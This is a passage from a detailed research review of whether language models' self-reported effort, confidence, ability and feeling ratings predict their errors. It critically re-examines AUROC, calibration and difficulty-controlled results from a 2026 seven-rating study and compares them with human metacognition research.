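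Another weakness of the average for closed models is that it covers only three models. On the Standard set, Gemini's accuracy hardly differed between answers with high and low confidence. Its resolution was 0.000 for confidence and 0.010 for effort. GPT's resolution was slightly higher for confidence (0.018) than for effort (0.016). Most of the 10.1 points probably come from Gemini.

Someone building a product would have to choose a rating before seeing the results, so it is more useful to know the effect of using effort for every model. The researchers divided the tasks into those with an objective answer and those that call for judgement, and picked the best rating for each group. They reported how much this improved on always using confidence and on always using effort. Subtracting the second improvement from the first gives effort's lead over confidence, shown in the second column below.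 The other columns give resolution on the Hard set, where higher is better.

| Model | Effort's lead in AUROC (points) | Confidence | Effort | Ability | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | −3.8 | 0.043 | 0.070 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | +3.5 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | +8.1 | 0.012 | 0.052 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.9 | 0.044 | 0.058 | 0.052 | 0.034 |
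| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +9.2 | 0.011 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | +5.8 | 0.023 | 0.049 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| Qwen 3 30B, instruction | +14.5 | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +2.8 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Phi 4 14B | +5.8 | 0.008 | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | +3.7 | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Qwen 3 4B, instruction | +8.9 | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
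| LLaMA 3.2 3B | +6.7 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

Effort has a higher AUROC than confidence for ten of the 12 models, with an average lead of about 5 points over all 12. On the Hard set, effort also has higher resolution than confidence for every model. For GPT, effort has higher resolution but a lower AUROC, partly because the AUROC figure covers both sets and the resolution figure covers only the Hard set. Resolution also counts any difference in accuracy between groups of answers, even one in the wrong direction. For example, if answers with an effort rating of 10 were right more often than answers with a rating of 7, resolution would go up and AUROC would go down.

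The lead of effort ratings depends on how the tasks are grouped. The researchers also sorted the tasks by type of reasoning, and for those groups the same subtraction gives an average lead of only about 2.5 points. Some of the advantage therefore seems to come from distinguishing between kinds of task.

Hoch and colleagues found the opposite in people, whose confidence was the better predictor of errors on short logic tasks. The seven-rating study had no human participants, so the difference may come from the tasks rather than the models.

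### Confidence does better within a single domain

Within each domain, effort was most often the best predictor of errors across all 12 models, but for GPT and Claude, confidence was most often the best.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues stress that confidence was not the best rating in a majority of cases. This is weak evidence against confidence, because they compared seven ratings, and if all were equally good, each would come first only one time in seven. Confidence came first more often than any other rating for two of the strongest models, which is a good result by that standard, though with about 400 questions per domain, some of the wins will be luck.

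Effort ratings can predict errors well across all the questions together but worse than confidence within each domain. Suppose a model rates its effort 7 on every chess problem and 2 on every question about chemical elements, and gets most of the chess problems wrong and most of the element questions right. High effort then predicts errors well in the mixed set, but it doesn't help distinguish wrong answers from right ones among the chess problems alone. Confidence ratings might instead be about the same for chess and chemistry but slightly lower for the wrong answers in each.

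The pooled result is useful to a company that runs a general assistant and wants a person to check doubtful answers, but a hospital that uses GPT only to code medical notes would do better to start with confidence ratings.

The subject of a task is little help in choosing which rating to use. On the Standard set, confidence was most often the best predictor of errors in understanding the world, understanding humans and known failures. On the Hard set, it was most often the best in three different domains, which were coding, mathematics and multilingual reasoning. Sorting tasks by the kind of thinking they require gives a clearer pattern. Effort predicted errors best on tasks that need reasoning, while ability or confidence did best on tasks that need recall.

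### Understanding and ability

Understanding ratings predicted errors slightly worse than confidence on average, and much worse for the larger models. GPT's understanding ratings had a resolution of 0.008 on the Hard set, less than a fifth of that of its confidence ratings. For most of the smaller models, understanding and confidence were about equally uninformative. Phi 4 14B is a partial exception, since understanding was most often its best predictor within domains on the Standard set.

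This isn't surprising, because a model can perfectly understand a question like "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" and not know the answer. Ratings of understanding should help mainly when the model has trouble with the wording, for example because it reads Wolof badly. GPT's understanding ratings on the Hard set were also much too high, which fits a model that understands the questions but fails to solve them.

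Ability is closer to confidence in meaning. "How able were you to solve this?" and "How sure are you that you solved it?" should usually get similar answers, and for most models the two ratings have similar resolution. Claude is the clearest exception. On the Hard set, its ability ratings had a resolution of 0.071, the highest for any rating from any model. The wording may matter, though nobody has tested this explanation. Rating ability means judging the model's own limits, while rating confidence means standing by a particular answer.

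### Adding effort to confidence, and combining all seven

A rating that predicts errors no better than confidence can still be worth collecting if it contains different information. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured how much pseudo-R² rose when they added each of the other ratings to confidence, one at a time.

Adding effort to confidence generally improved predictions the most. For open-weight models, it raised pseudo-R² by up to 0.11 on the Standard set and up to 0.14 on the Hard set. The closed models gained less than 0.05 from any single rating on the Standard set, but more on the Hard set, where adding ability raised Claude's pseudo-R² by 0.115. Adding all six ratings raised pseudo-R² by up to 0.17. These increases are large, since the researchers consider a pseudo-R² of 0.2 an excellent fit. Effort would have added almost nothing if it were just the inverse of confidence.

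They then tried three ways of combining all seven ratings into one score. The first was a simple average. The second was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The third was gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the mistakes of those before it. They trained the two tree methods on four-fifths of the answers and tested them on the rest, rotating until every answer had been in the test group. The table shows the change in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with a regression on confidence alone.

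| Method | Closed, Standard | Closed, Hard | Open-weight, Standard | Open-weight, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | −12.1 | −11.0 | −6.8 | −10.0 |
| Random forest | +3.3 | +8.2 | +9.2 | +14.7 |
| Gradient boosting | +5.3 | +10.7 | +10.7 | +16.9 |

The simple average of the seven ratings predicted errors less well than confidence alone in all four cases. It gives self-esteem the same weight as effort, although self-esteem ratings predict errors only weakly.

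The learned combinations worked much better, but training them requires answers already marked right or wrong. Some of their gain may also disappear on kinds of task missing from the training data. Ordinary cross-validation puts questions from the same task in both the training and test groups. A tree method can then learn that a certain pattern of ratings, say high effort with middling pleasantness, is typical of chess problems, and that the language model usually gets chess problems wrong. Holding out whole tasks would show how much of the gain remains.

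In the table, gradient boosting improved error prediction for the closed models by 5.3 points on the Standard set, while the best single rating improved it by 10.1. This is puzzling, because a method that has access to the best rating should not do so much worse than that rating alone. The baselines differ slightly, since a regression can learn to reverse a rating that predicts in the wrong direction, but the gap is another reason to be wary of the 10.1-point figure.

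The tree methods also produce a score for how much each rating contributed. Effort ranked first in all four cases, ability ranked second in three, and confidence never ranked in the top two. The usual version of this score tends to be higher for inputs with many different values, so effort may rank first partly because its ratings are more spread out.

### Does a better confidence prompt close the gap?

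Confidence might have predicted errors less well only because the researchers used such a basic prompt to elicit it. To check this, they tested three more elaborate prompts from Xiong and colleagues on four models and the same five Standard tasks they had used to check consistency. In the first prompt, the model reasons step by step before it answers. In the second, it breaks the problem into steps and rates its confidence in each step and in the result. In the third, it gives four guesses with a confidence rating for each.

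All three prompts improved on the basic request for confidence. GPT's confidence reached an AUROC of 0.88 with the multi-step prompt and 0.89 with four guesses, and its plain ability rating also scored 0.89. Claude's ability rating scored 0.89 too, higher than its confidence under any prompt. Effort was the best rating for the two open-weight models, scoring 0.89 for Qwen and 0.83 for LLaMA, well above their confidence under any prompt. Asking for a single rating after the answer worked at least as well as methods that make the model write much more.

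A problem with this comparison is that the prompts change the answers as well as the ratings, since a model that reasons first will solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. Each prompt's AUROC therefore measures how well the ratings predict a different set of mistakes.

The five tasks also differ widely in difficulty. The 12 models averaged 89% on causal reasoning, 60% on reading comprehension, 57% on unscrambling words, 24% on finding a checkmate and 4% on the pronunciation of Japanese characters. Given these accuracies and the number of questions in each task, a rating that only identified the task would have an AUROC of about 0.8. An AUROC of 0.89 for effort is better than that, but it is much less of an improvement than it would be over chance (0.5). A fairer test would use tasks of similar difficulty.

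### Is effort better calibrated?

The next table shows the calibration error and the resolution of five ratings, averaged over the 12 models. The calibration error here is the squared version from the Brier score, so a rating that is always 20 points too high has an error of 0.04.

| Rating | Calibration error, Standard | Resolution, Standard | Calibration error, Hard | Resolution, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
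| Effort | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Ability | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.175 | 0.027 |
| Confidence | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.202 | 0.020 |
| Understanding | 0.065 | 0.009 | 0.227 | 0.018 |
| Pleasantness | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.107 | 0.013 |

Effort ranks first in every column. On the Hard set, confidence was too high for all 12 models, by 42 points on average. The probability of success calculated from effort was too high by 13 points on average and slightly too low for two models. On the Standard set, confidence was better calibrated in larger models, where it was almost as good as effort, but on the Hard set it was far too high even in the largest models.

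There are exceptions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues write that effort had the lowest ECE across all models, but this can't be right for Claude on the Standard set, where effort underestimated the model's accuracy by 17 points and confidence by only 2.5. Confidence was also better calibrated than effort for the instruction version of Qwen 3 30B on that set.

A more basic problem is that an effort rating isn't a probability. The researchers' scaling treats the lowest effort rating as certain success and the highest as certain failure, but the models weren't told this, and there is no reason a rating in the middle of the scale should mean a 50% chance of being right. If a model's ratings are near the middle of the scale and its accuracy is near 50%, effort will look well calibrated by coincidence.

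The researchers make this argument about pleasantness, which has a lower calibration error than confidence on both sets. They dismiss that result because pleasantness ratings tend to stay near the middle whether the answer is right or wrong. They do not apply the same test to effort, but their figures make it possible. A forecaster that always stated a 50% chance of success would have an average calibration error of 0.030 across the six models with a reported accuracy on the Hard set. For the same models, effort's average error is 0.029 and confidence's is 0.134.

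Effort ratings are therefore no better calibrated than a constant guess of 50%. On hard questions, stated confidence is calibrated much worse than that constant guess.

Resolution gives much better evidence than calibration error does that effort ratings contain information about mistakes. The constant guess has a resolution of zero because it never changes, while the resolution of effort ratings averages 0.056 for these six models, against 0.030 for confidence. Resolution also does not depend on how the ratings are scaled, and with 3,300 questions chance would add less than 0.001 to it.

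A developer who has a set of answers marked right or wrong could use it to correct most of the calibration error in the effort or confidence rating, and effort would still be better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Without such a set, a user can't tell from an effort rating of 6 how likely the model is to be right.

### Why might effort work better?

Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that effort ratings predict errors better because they are more spread out. Across all models and tasks, 37.3% of the confidence ratings were 10, the highest possible, while only 6.0% of the effort ratings were 1, the equivalent end of that scale. They also report that the effort ratings covered the whole scale and varied much more than the confidence or ability ratings.

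Clustering lowers AUROC because ties count as half. Suppose 37% of a model's right answers and 37% of its wrong answers have a confidence rating of 10. Then about 14% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied at 10. Ranking all of these pairs correctly would raise the model's AUROC by about 7 points, which is as large as effort's typical lead. Ties at 9 and 8 would lower AUROC further, so clustering could explain much of the difference.

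The researchers also compared tasks. The AUROC for confidence tended to be higher on tasks where the confidence ratings varied more (rank correlation 0.32), and the same was true of ability (0.33). For effort, the correlation was only 0.04. They conclude that effort remains informative even when its ratings vary little. A simpler explanation is that effort ratings varied enough on almost every task for extra variation to make no difference.

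They also attribute the clustering of confidence to alignment training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. This is plausible, since assistants learn from people who like confident answers but don't reward claims that a task was easy. But the experiment included no base models, so it can't test this explanation.

Newer models still give confidence ratings from a narrow range. In *K-Bench* (2026), three models judged the work of AI agents on scientific requests and stated their confidence in each judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most confident, with an average of 0.92, while Grok 4.5 averaged 0.86 and Qwen 3.8 Max 0.83. Only 1.5% of the 4,806 judgements had a confidence below 0.7. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored texts on 13 qualities. About 30% of the scores came with a confidence of exactly 0.80, and confidence was almost no help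 in predicting which scores were far from the seven models' consensus. Neither study asked the models to rate their effort, so it is unclear whether effort ratings from newer models would be more useful.

If clustering is the main problem, a finer scale might help confidence predict errors as well as effort does. Dai and Wang found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 10. The seven-rating study used a ten-point scale for every rating, which probably hurts a rating that uses only the top few points more than one that uses them all. Comparing effort and confidence on a 20-point scale would take few resources.

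The order of the questions is a less likely explanation, because the confidence ratings hardly changed when the researchers asked for each rating separately.

### Questionnaires about general ability

No independent group appears to have repeated the seven-rating experiment since it came out in May 2026. In the closest earlier studies, models report their self-efficacy, which resembles the ability rating but usually concerns the model's general ability.

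*Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Jackson, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, a ten-statement questionnaire written for people. One statement is "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort." The model rates each statement from 1, "not at all true", to 4, "exactly true", so totals range from 10 to 40. Each model filled in the questionnaire without doing a task, and again after three mathematics questions, three common-sense questions and three summaries.

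When the researchers repeated the questionnaire three times, 95% of the individual ratings were identical, but the totals had no clear connection with performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 18 in every condition and did its tasks accurately. Grok 4 scored 31 in every condition, the highest average of any model, and left important details out of two of its three summaries.

The study could hardly have found a connection between self-ratings and errors, even if there was one, because all ten models got every mathematics and common-sense question right. That left only three summaries to tell the models apart. The study also can't show whether a model rates itself lower after a mistake, because each rating covers three answers.

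The study by Jackson and colleagues gives some evidence about what the ratings depend on. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 10, the lowest possible total, when it had done no task, and 30 after the mathematics questions. A smaller Qwen3 model's score fell from 29 to 19, although it had answered all the mathematics questions correctly. In explaining their ratings, the larger Qwen3 model denied that it could make an effort at all, while GPT-5 took effort to mean processing a problem with enough context. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect a model's style of talking about itself.

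The seven-rating study largely avoids this problem, because it compares each model's ratings only with other ratings by the same model. If one model treats effort as computation and another treats it as something only people have, their average ratings will differ, but each model's ratings can still be higher for its wrong answers. Comparing an effort rating of 4 from one model with a 6 from another would still be a mistake.

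The tone of a prompt can also shift these ratings. In *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) added encouraging, challenging or critical remarks to prompts for GPT-3.5. Encouragement raised its self-efficacy scores and criticism tended to lower them, on both easy and hard tasks. Accuracy did not follow the same pattern. On nine difficult tasks, it averaged 58.5% with critical remarks and 56.6% without them, though nearly all of that rise came from one task that involved tracking shuffled objects. Criticizing a model may therefore lower its self-rating without making its work worse. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the scores predicted errors.

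A model's general rating of its abilities may not match how it handles a particular request either. In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence in handling six kinds of request that are difficult or impossible for them, such as retrieving live data. They then sent the models more than 900 requests of these kinds and recorded how often each model answered without admitting a limitation. GPT-4's behaviour mostly matched its ratings. Mixtral 8x7B correctly stated no confidence at all in handling images and other sensory data, yet it answered more than half of such requests without warning the user.

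## Do the ratings say more than how hard the question looks?

High effort ratings might go with wrong answers for two reasons. A model might detect trouble it had with a particular answer, or it might only recognise that the question belongs to a kind that models often get wrong, much as a student can tell that the last problem on an exam will be hard before starting it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues grant that either could explain why ratings are more favourable on easier tasks. The difference matters most when a model gets an easy-looking question wrong, because a model that only recognises hard questions would give no warning.

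### A good score without spotting a single error

In the chess and chemistry example, effort ratings did well on the mixed set just by separating the two subjects. To see how large this advantage can be, suppose a model answers 100 questions in each of two tasks and gives every question within a task the same effort rating.

| | Right | Wrong | Effort rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 90 | 10 | always 2 |
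| Task B | 30 | 70 | always 7 |

Within either task, the ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.50. Pooling the 200 answers, 120 right and 80 wrong, gives 9,600 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. In 6,300 of these, the right answer is from task A, the wrong one is from task B, and the right one has the lower effort rating. Another 3,000 pairs are ties, which count as half, and in the remaining 300 the wrong answer has the lower rating. The pooled AUROC is therefore (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600, or 0.81.

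Someone with time to check 100 answers could use these ratings to decide to check all of task B, which would find 70 of the 80 errors. But they could make the same choice from the task names alone, and the ratings don't help find the ten errors in task A.

If confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.65 both within each task and overall, they would seem much worse than these effort ratings, even though only the confidence ratings would help find errors within a task.

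The seven-rating study shows signs of this effect. For each model and subject domain, Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied between tasks. The ratings tended to have a higher AUROC where accuracy varied more, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.54 for effort, ability, understanding and confidence. The researchers see this as a strength of the ratings, since a general assistant also gets questions of widely varying difficulty. But pooling alone would produce the same pattern. Pooling seems to help all four ratings about equally, so these correlations don't explain why effort often outperforms confidence.

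Pooling could still explain effort's lead if effort ratings were better than confidence ratings at ranking whole tasks by difficulty. LLaMA 3.3 70B fits this explanation. Across the tasks in the Hard set, the rank correlation between its average rating and its accuracy was −0.75 for effort but only 0.20 for confidence, and effort's AUROC was about 9 points higher. For GPT 5.2 mini, both ratings ranked the hard tasks very well (−0.93 and 0.88), and effort had no lead in AUROC. However, the instruction version of Qwen 3 4B doesn't fit. Its confidence ranked the hard tasks much better than its effort did (0.80 against −0.27), yet effort's AUROC was about 9 points higher. These correlations are rough because the Hard set has only about a dozen tasks.

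### Reasoning tasks and retrieval tasks

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the kind of thinking they require, using five classification schemes. One scheme divides tasks by the type of knowledge involved, and another by whether they call for fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) or slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Three language models other than the 12 under study classified the tasks by majority vote, with moderate agreement. The table gives the AUROC for some of the groups, pooling the answers of all 12 models.

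| Kind of task | Confidence | Effort | Best of the seven ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 | ability, 0.856 |
| Conceptual knowledge | 0.642 | 0.698 | effort |
| Procedural knowledge | 0.681 | 0.769 | effort |
| System 1 | 0.697 | 0.665 | ability, 0.718 |
| System 2 | 0.638 | 0.722 | effort |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.592 | 0.624 | effort |
| Causal reasoning | 0.587 | 0.540 | understanding, 0.600 |

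It makes sense that effort ratings predict correctness poorly on factual questions, because a model can give the wrong year for an obscure battle as easily as the right year for a famous one. This suggests that effort and ability ratings don't measure the same thing. But ability ratings may still reflect how hard the question looks, since it is usually obvious that a battle is obscure.

Effort generally outperforms the other ratings on reasoning tasks, but not on causal reasoning, where it is barely above chance. In six of the eight causal reasoning tasks, models pick out causes in Hindi, Bengali or Malayalam. If effort ratings mainly distinguish between kinds of task, they should do badly on tasks this similar. However, this is only one group, and confidence did little better.

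The table pools models as well as tasks, so a rating can also score well by distinguishing strong models from weak ones. Larger models tend to report less effort. If they are also right more often, low reported effort will correlate with right answers even if no model can tell which of its own answers are wrong.

### What remains within a single task

One analysis avoids both kinds of pooling. Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for every model on every task, keeping the best of the seven ratings each time. They then estimated how this AUROC depends on the kind of task, allowing for the model and its accuracy. The next table compares these estimates with AUROCs that were calculated on pooled tasks for each model separately and then averaged across models.

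| Kind of task | Tasks pooled | Single tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.808 | 0.729 |
| Conceptual knowledge | 0.716 | 0.644 |
| Procedural knowledge | 0.768 | 0.652 |
| System 1 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| System 2 | 0.736 | 0.639 |

The AUROC is lower for single tasks in every row, even though the researchers could choose a different rating for each model and task. For procedural tasks, which include programming and chess problems, more than 40% of the advantage over chance disappears. Across the five schemes, the AUROC for the reference group, which is the largest or close to it, is only about 0.63 to 0.68. Tasks that only require retrieving a fact have an AUROC of about 0.76, which is 0.134 higher than that of commonsense tasks.

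Even the single-task figures are probably too high, because the researchers again picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. Many tasks have between 50 and 150 questions. If half the answers were right and the seven ratings were useless and independent, the best of them would average an AUROC of about 0.61 with 50 questions and 0.56 with 150. The real ratings are correlated, which reduces this effect, but luck could account for a good part of the difference between 0.50 and 0.65.

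The advantage of retrieval tasks may be the least certain of these results. Only three tasks test retrieval, and two of them are sets of 75 questions about chemical elements. On one of those sets, the models averaged 93% correct, or about five wrong answers each. With so few errors, the best of seven ratings unrelated to correctness would reach an AUROC of roughly 0.68 by chance.

The ratings probably help find errors within a task, but much less than the pooled scores suggest. This analysis can't show whether effort still finds errors better than confidence within single tasks, because the best rating could differ from task to task.

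The study's practical advice is to choose a rating based on the type of task, when that is known, for example ability or confidence for factual questions. Choosing the best rating for each type of task barely helped GPT 5.2 mini, raising its average AUROC by at most 0.008 over always using confidence under every scheme. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the gain ranged from 0.015 to 0.109, depending on the scheme. Both models' gains would probably be smaller on new answers, since the researchers chose and tested the ratings on the same answers.

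### Allowing for length and difficulty

If effort ratings only reflected something simple about the question, such as its length, they should not help predict whether an answer is right once the length is known. To test this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues fitted a regression for each model that predicted whether answers were right from the lengths of the prompt and the response, then added one rating and measured the increase in pseudo-R².

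Effort ratings correlated only weakly with prompt length (0.29 on the Standard set and 0.13 on the Hard set). After allowing for both lengths, adding effort still improved the prediction significantly for all 12 models. But length is a poor measure of difficulty. Mathematicians have worked for centuries on the short question of whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12 models, rate the difficulty of every question from 1 to 10. It rated difficulty for a typical language model in one run and for a typical college graduate in another. It saw the questions but not the 12 models' answers. The table gives the average increase in pseudo-R² from adding each self-rating, first after allowing for both lengths and then for both difficulty ratings instead.

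| Rating | Standard, after length | Standard, after difficulty | Hard, after length | Hard, after difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.083 | 0.006 |
| Ability | 0.061 | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| Confidence | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| Understanding | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.056 | 0.006 |

When the researchers controlled for difficulty instead of length, effort lost more than nine-tenths of its contribution and confidence lost about five-sixths. Effort had ranked first but fell behind confidence on both sets, except on the Standard set when the researchers controlled only for how hard the questions were for people (0.020 against 0.018).

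Bhattacharyya and colleagues emphasise that the ratings mostly remain statistically significant. On the Hard set, effort was significant for only six of the 12 models when the regression included difficulty for people, with or without difficulty for language models. Confidence was significant for six models when the regression included only difficulty for language models. Ability was the most consistent, remaining significant for most models in all three versions of the regression. But with about 3,300 questions, an increase in pseudo-R² of only about 0.001 would usually be significant, so effort must have added almost nothing for the six models where it was not.

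These results are the best evidence that the advantage of effort ratings over confidence ratings comes mainly from the difficulty of the questions. They don't show that the models were judging only how hard the questions looked. A model that could detect when it was having trouble would have more trouble on hard questions, so its ratings would partly match an outsider's difficulty ratings. Controlling for difficulty would therefore also remove some real self-monitoring.

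The remaining contribution isn't clear evidence of self-monitoring either. Opus 4.7 rated difficulty only in whole numbers and must have misjudged some questions. Where it rated a question too low, a model's effort rating could improve the prediction just because it is a second estimate of the question's difficulty.

A developer can get most of the information in an effort rating from a stronger model that sees only the question. This may cost more than asking the answering model for one extra number, but it doesn't depend on that model's ability to judge itself.

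### Larger models and agreement between models

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that larger models reported less effort, with a rank correlation between size and effort of −0.45 on the Standard set and −0.25 on the Hard set. For confidence, the correlations were 0.25 and −0.08. If effort ratings only described how hard a question is, large and small models should give the same question about the same rating. The researchers therefore infer that effort depends on how a particular model copes with a task.

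Self-esteem ratings weaken this argument. They correlated with size even more strongly than effort did, at −0.54 on the Standard set and −0.47 on the Hard set, although they are among the worst predictors of errors. Understanding ratings also rose clearly with size but did not predict errors very well. Larger models may simply use these scales differently, perhaps because of their training. A model that subtracted two points from every effort rating would appear to find everything easier, but its ratings would be no better at predicting its errors.

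The models' effort ratings also put the tasks in largely the same order. For each model, the researchers ranked the tasks by average rating, then compared the 12 rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For effort, W was 0.83 on the Standard set and 0.81 on the Hard set, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.8 between any two models. Agreement was lower for confidence, where W was 0.57 and 0.58, or an average correlation of slightly more than 0.5.

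We would expect strong agreement if models judge effort by the kind of task, since all 12 see the same tasks. But models also tend to struggle with the same things, so accurate self-monitoring would produce some agreement too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that agreement is also strong because the average effort ratings are further apart, so small variations are less likely to change their order. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the ratings are further apart.

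The researchers also point out that models report more effort on System 2 tasks than on System 1 tasks, even when the tasks within each group look quite different, which they think surface features alone can't easily explain. But a model could rate a programming problem as more work than a trivia question without attempting either. The three models that classified the tasks made a similar distinction without rating any work of their own.

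All 12 models answered the same questions, so a better test would be to check whether GPT's effort ratings predict GPT's errors better than Claude's effort ratings do. If Claude's worked just as well, GPT's ratings would probably contain little information about GPT itself. Researchers could also have one model answer the same question many times and compare its ratings for the right and wrong answers. Because the question wouldn't change, its difficulty couldn't explain any difference.

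### Does reported effort match the work done?

Effort ratings are easier to check than ratings of dimensions such as pleasantness, because researchers can measure something like effort. A reasoning model may write anywhere from a few dozen to many thousands of tokens before its answer. If its effort ratings reflect the work it did, they should rise with the number of tokens.

The seven-rating study checks only indirectly whether effort ratings track the work a model does. The correlation between effort ratings and response length was 0.14 on the Standard set and 0.10 on the Hard set, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the response or reasoning is not the main influence on the ratings. But response length is a poor measure of work when the reply is mostly a short answer in a JSON object, and the full reasoning of closed models is usually hidden. Effort ratings could still correlate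 more strongly with the number of reasoning tokens.

Other research measures effort by counting reasoning tokens instead of asking the model to rate it. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) does this for GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B, and calls the count the standard but coarse measure. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tests how people and models process invented words, and finds that OpenAI's o4-mini tended to use more reasoning tokens on the items that took people longer. So token counts can reflect difficulty, at least for some models and tasks.

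Models may do less work when problems get too hard. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025) gave older reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. OpenAI's o3-mini used more tokens as the puzzles grew to a size of about 100, then fewer as they grew further. On its high effort setting, it solved larger puzzles but also used more tokens on small ones it could already solve. If such a model reported high effort after a short attempt at a very large puzzle, its rating would match the puzzle's difficulty but not the amount of work it did.

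More work doesn't always mean a worse answer either. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on tasks that involve operating a computer. Across the ten models, those that used more reasoning tokens tended to succeed less often, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But when the researchers raised each model's reasoning setting from low to high, five models improved significantly, four stayed about the same and only Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse. Its success rate fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it used up its 20-step limit on repetitive reasoning.

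Reversing effort ratings before scoring is reasonable only if effort rises because the question is harder. If effort rises because the model was given more time to think, more effort may mean a better answer. An accurate effort rating would rise in both cases, so it might predict errors less well than a difficulty rating.

GPT-OSS 20B would suit a direct test because it has low, medium and high reasoning settings and was also in the seven-rating study. Researchers could give it the same questions at each setting and ask it to rate its effort each time. If the ratings rose with the number of tokens, they would depend on the work as well as the question. This wouldn't prove that the model can observe its own computation, because it might only be judging the length of the reasoning text it had just written.

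Scheiter, Ackerman and Hoogerheide (2020) propose much the same check for people in *Looking at Mental Effort Appraisals Through a Metacognitive Lens*. They would compare effort ratings with objective measures of effort to see how closely the two correlate.

### What effort ratings reflect in people

Hoch and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in 2023, using the time people took as the objective measure. In three online experiments with a total of 746 participants, people solved misleading word problems, identified the unused piece in a geometric puzzle, or matched rotated figures. One of the word problems gives the distance between neighbouring soldiers in a row of 25 and asks for the length of the row. It is easy to multiply by 25 by mistake, instead of by the 24 gaps. After each problem, participants gave only the kind of rating assigned to their group. The table shows the average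 correlations within each person's answers.

| What people rated | Correlation with time taken | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Effort they invested | 0.49 | −0.18 |
| Effort the problem required | 0.46 | −0.25 |
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.41 | −0.32 |
| Confidence in the answer | −0.21 | 0.41 |

The two columns use different kinds of correlation, so values can only be compared within a column. Invested effort had the strongest correlation with time and the weakest with correctness. On the word problems, its correlation with correctness was only −0.06 and could have been due to chance. This makes sense because people who work harder on a trick question are more likely to see through the trick.

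Bhattacharyya and colleagues also ask about invested effort, but in people, difficulty ratings predicted correctness better than effort ratings did. When a model's effort ratings predict errors well, the model may be treating the effort question as one about difficulty, which the wording allows. In *Developing the Mental Effort and Load–Translingual Scale (MEL-TS)*, Endres, Bender and colleagues (2025) developed separate questions for the effort people deliberately invest and the load they passively experience, partly because languages differ in how they express these ideas. Asking models both kinds of question would show whether they make the same distinction.

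Research on learning also suggests that people's effort ratings are only weakly related to their results. *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (David, Biwer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier studies and found that learners who reported more effort tended to judge that they had learned less (a standardised coefficient of −0.19). Those judgements in turn predicted how much they had learned (0.29). Effort was related to the outcome only indirectly, through these judgements (−0.05). In the pooled results for language models, by contrast, effort adds a good deal of information to confidence, but those results concern whether a single answer is correct, not how much was learned.

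The way researchers calculate the scores may explain much of the apparent difference between people and models. Each participant in the experiments by Hoch and colleagues solved only one kind of problem, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not raise the score for effort ratings. The main results for language models combine tasks as different as naming chemical elements and competitive programming. A fair comparison with people would require calculating the AUROC of effort and confidence separately for each model on each task, without choosing the better of the two ratings afterwards.

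## What do ratings of feeling measure?

Three of the seven ratings that Bhattacharyya and colleagues collect concern feeling: pleasantness, self-esteem and goal. Some researchers and developers treat such ratings as evidence about a model's internal state, as well as possible warnings of errors. To support that use, they have to compare the ratings with something inside the model, because a link between the ratings and correct answers is not enough.

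### Affective ratings and errors

Human research gave some reason to include these ratings. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite studies that link pleasantness to performance on cognitive tasks and to moral judgement, and self-esteem to success in learning. In language models, the three ratings predicted errors poorly. None reached an AUROC of 0.65 for the larger models, and adding any one of them to confidence hardly improved predictions. One of the three was only occasionally the best rating in a subject domain.

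The resolution figures for the Hard set are less clear-cut.

| Model | Confidence | Pleasantness | Goal | Self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.039 |
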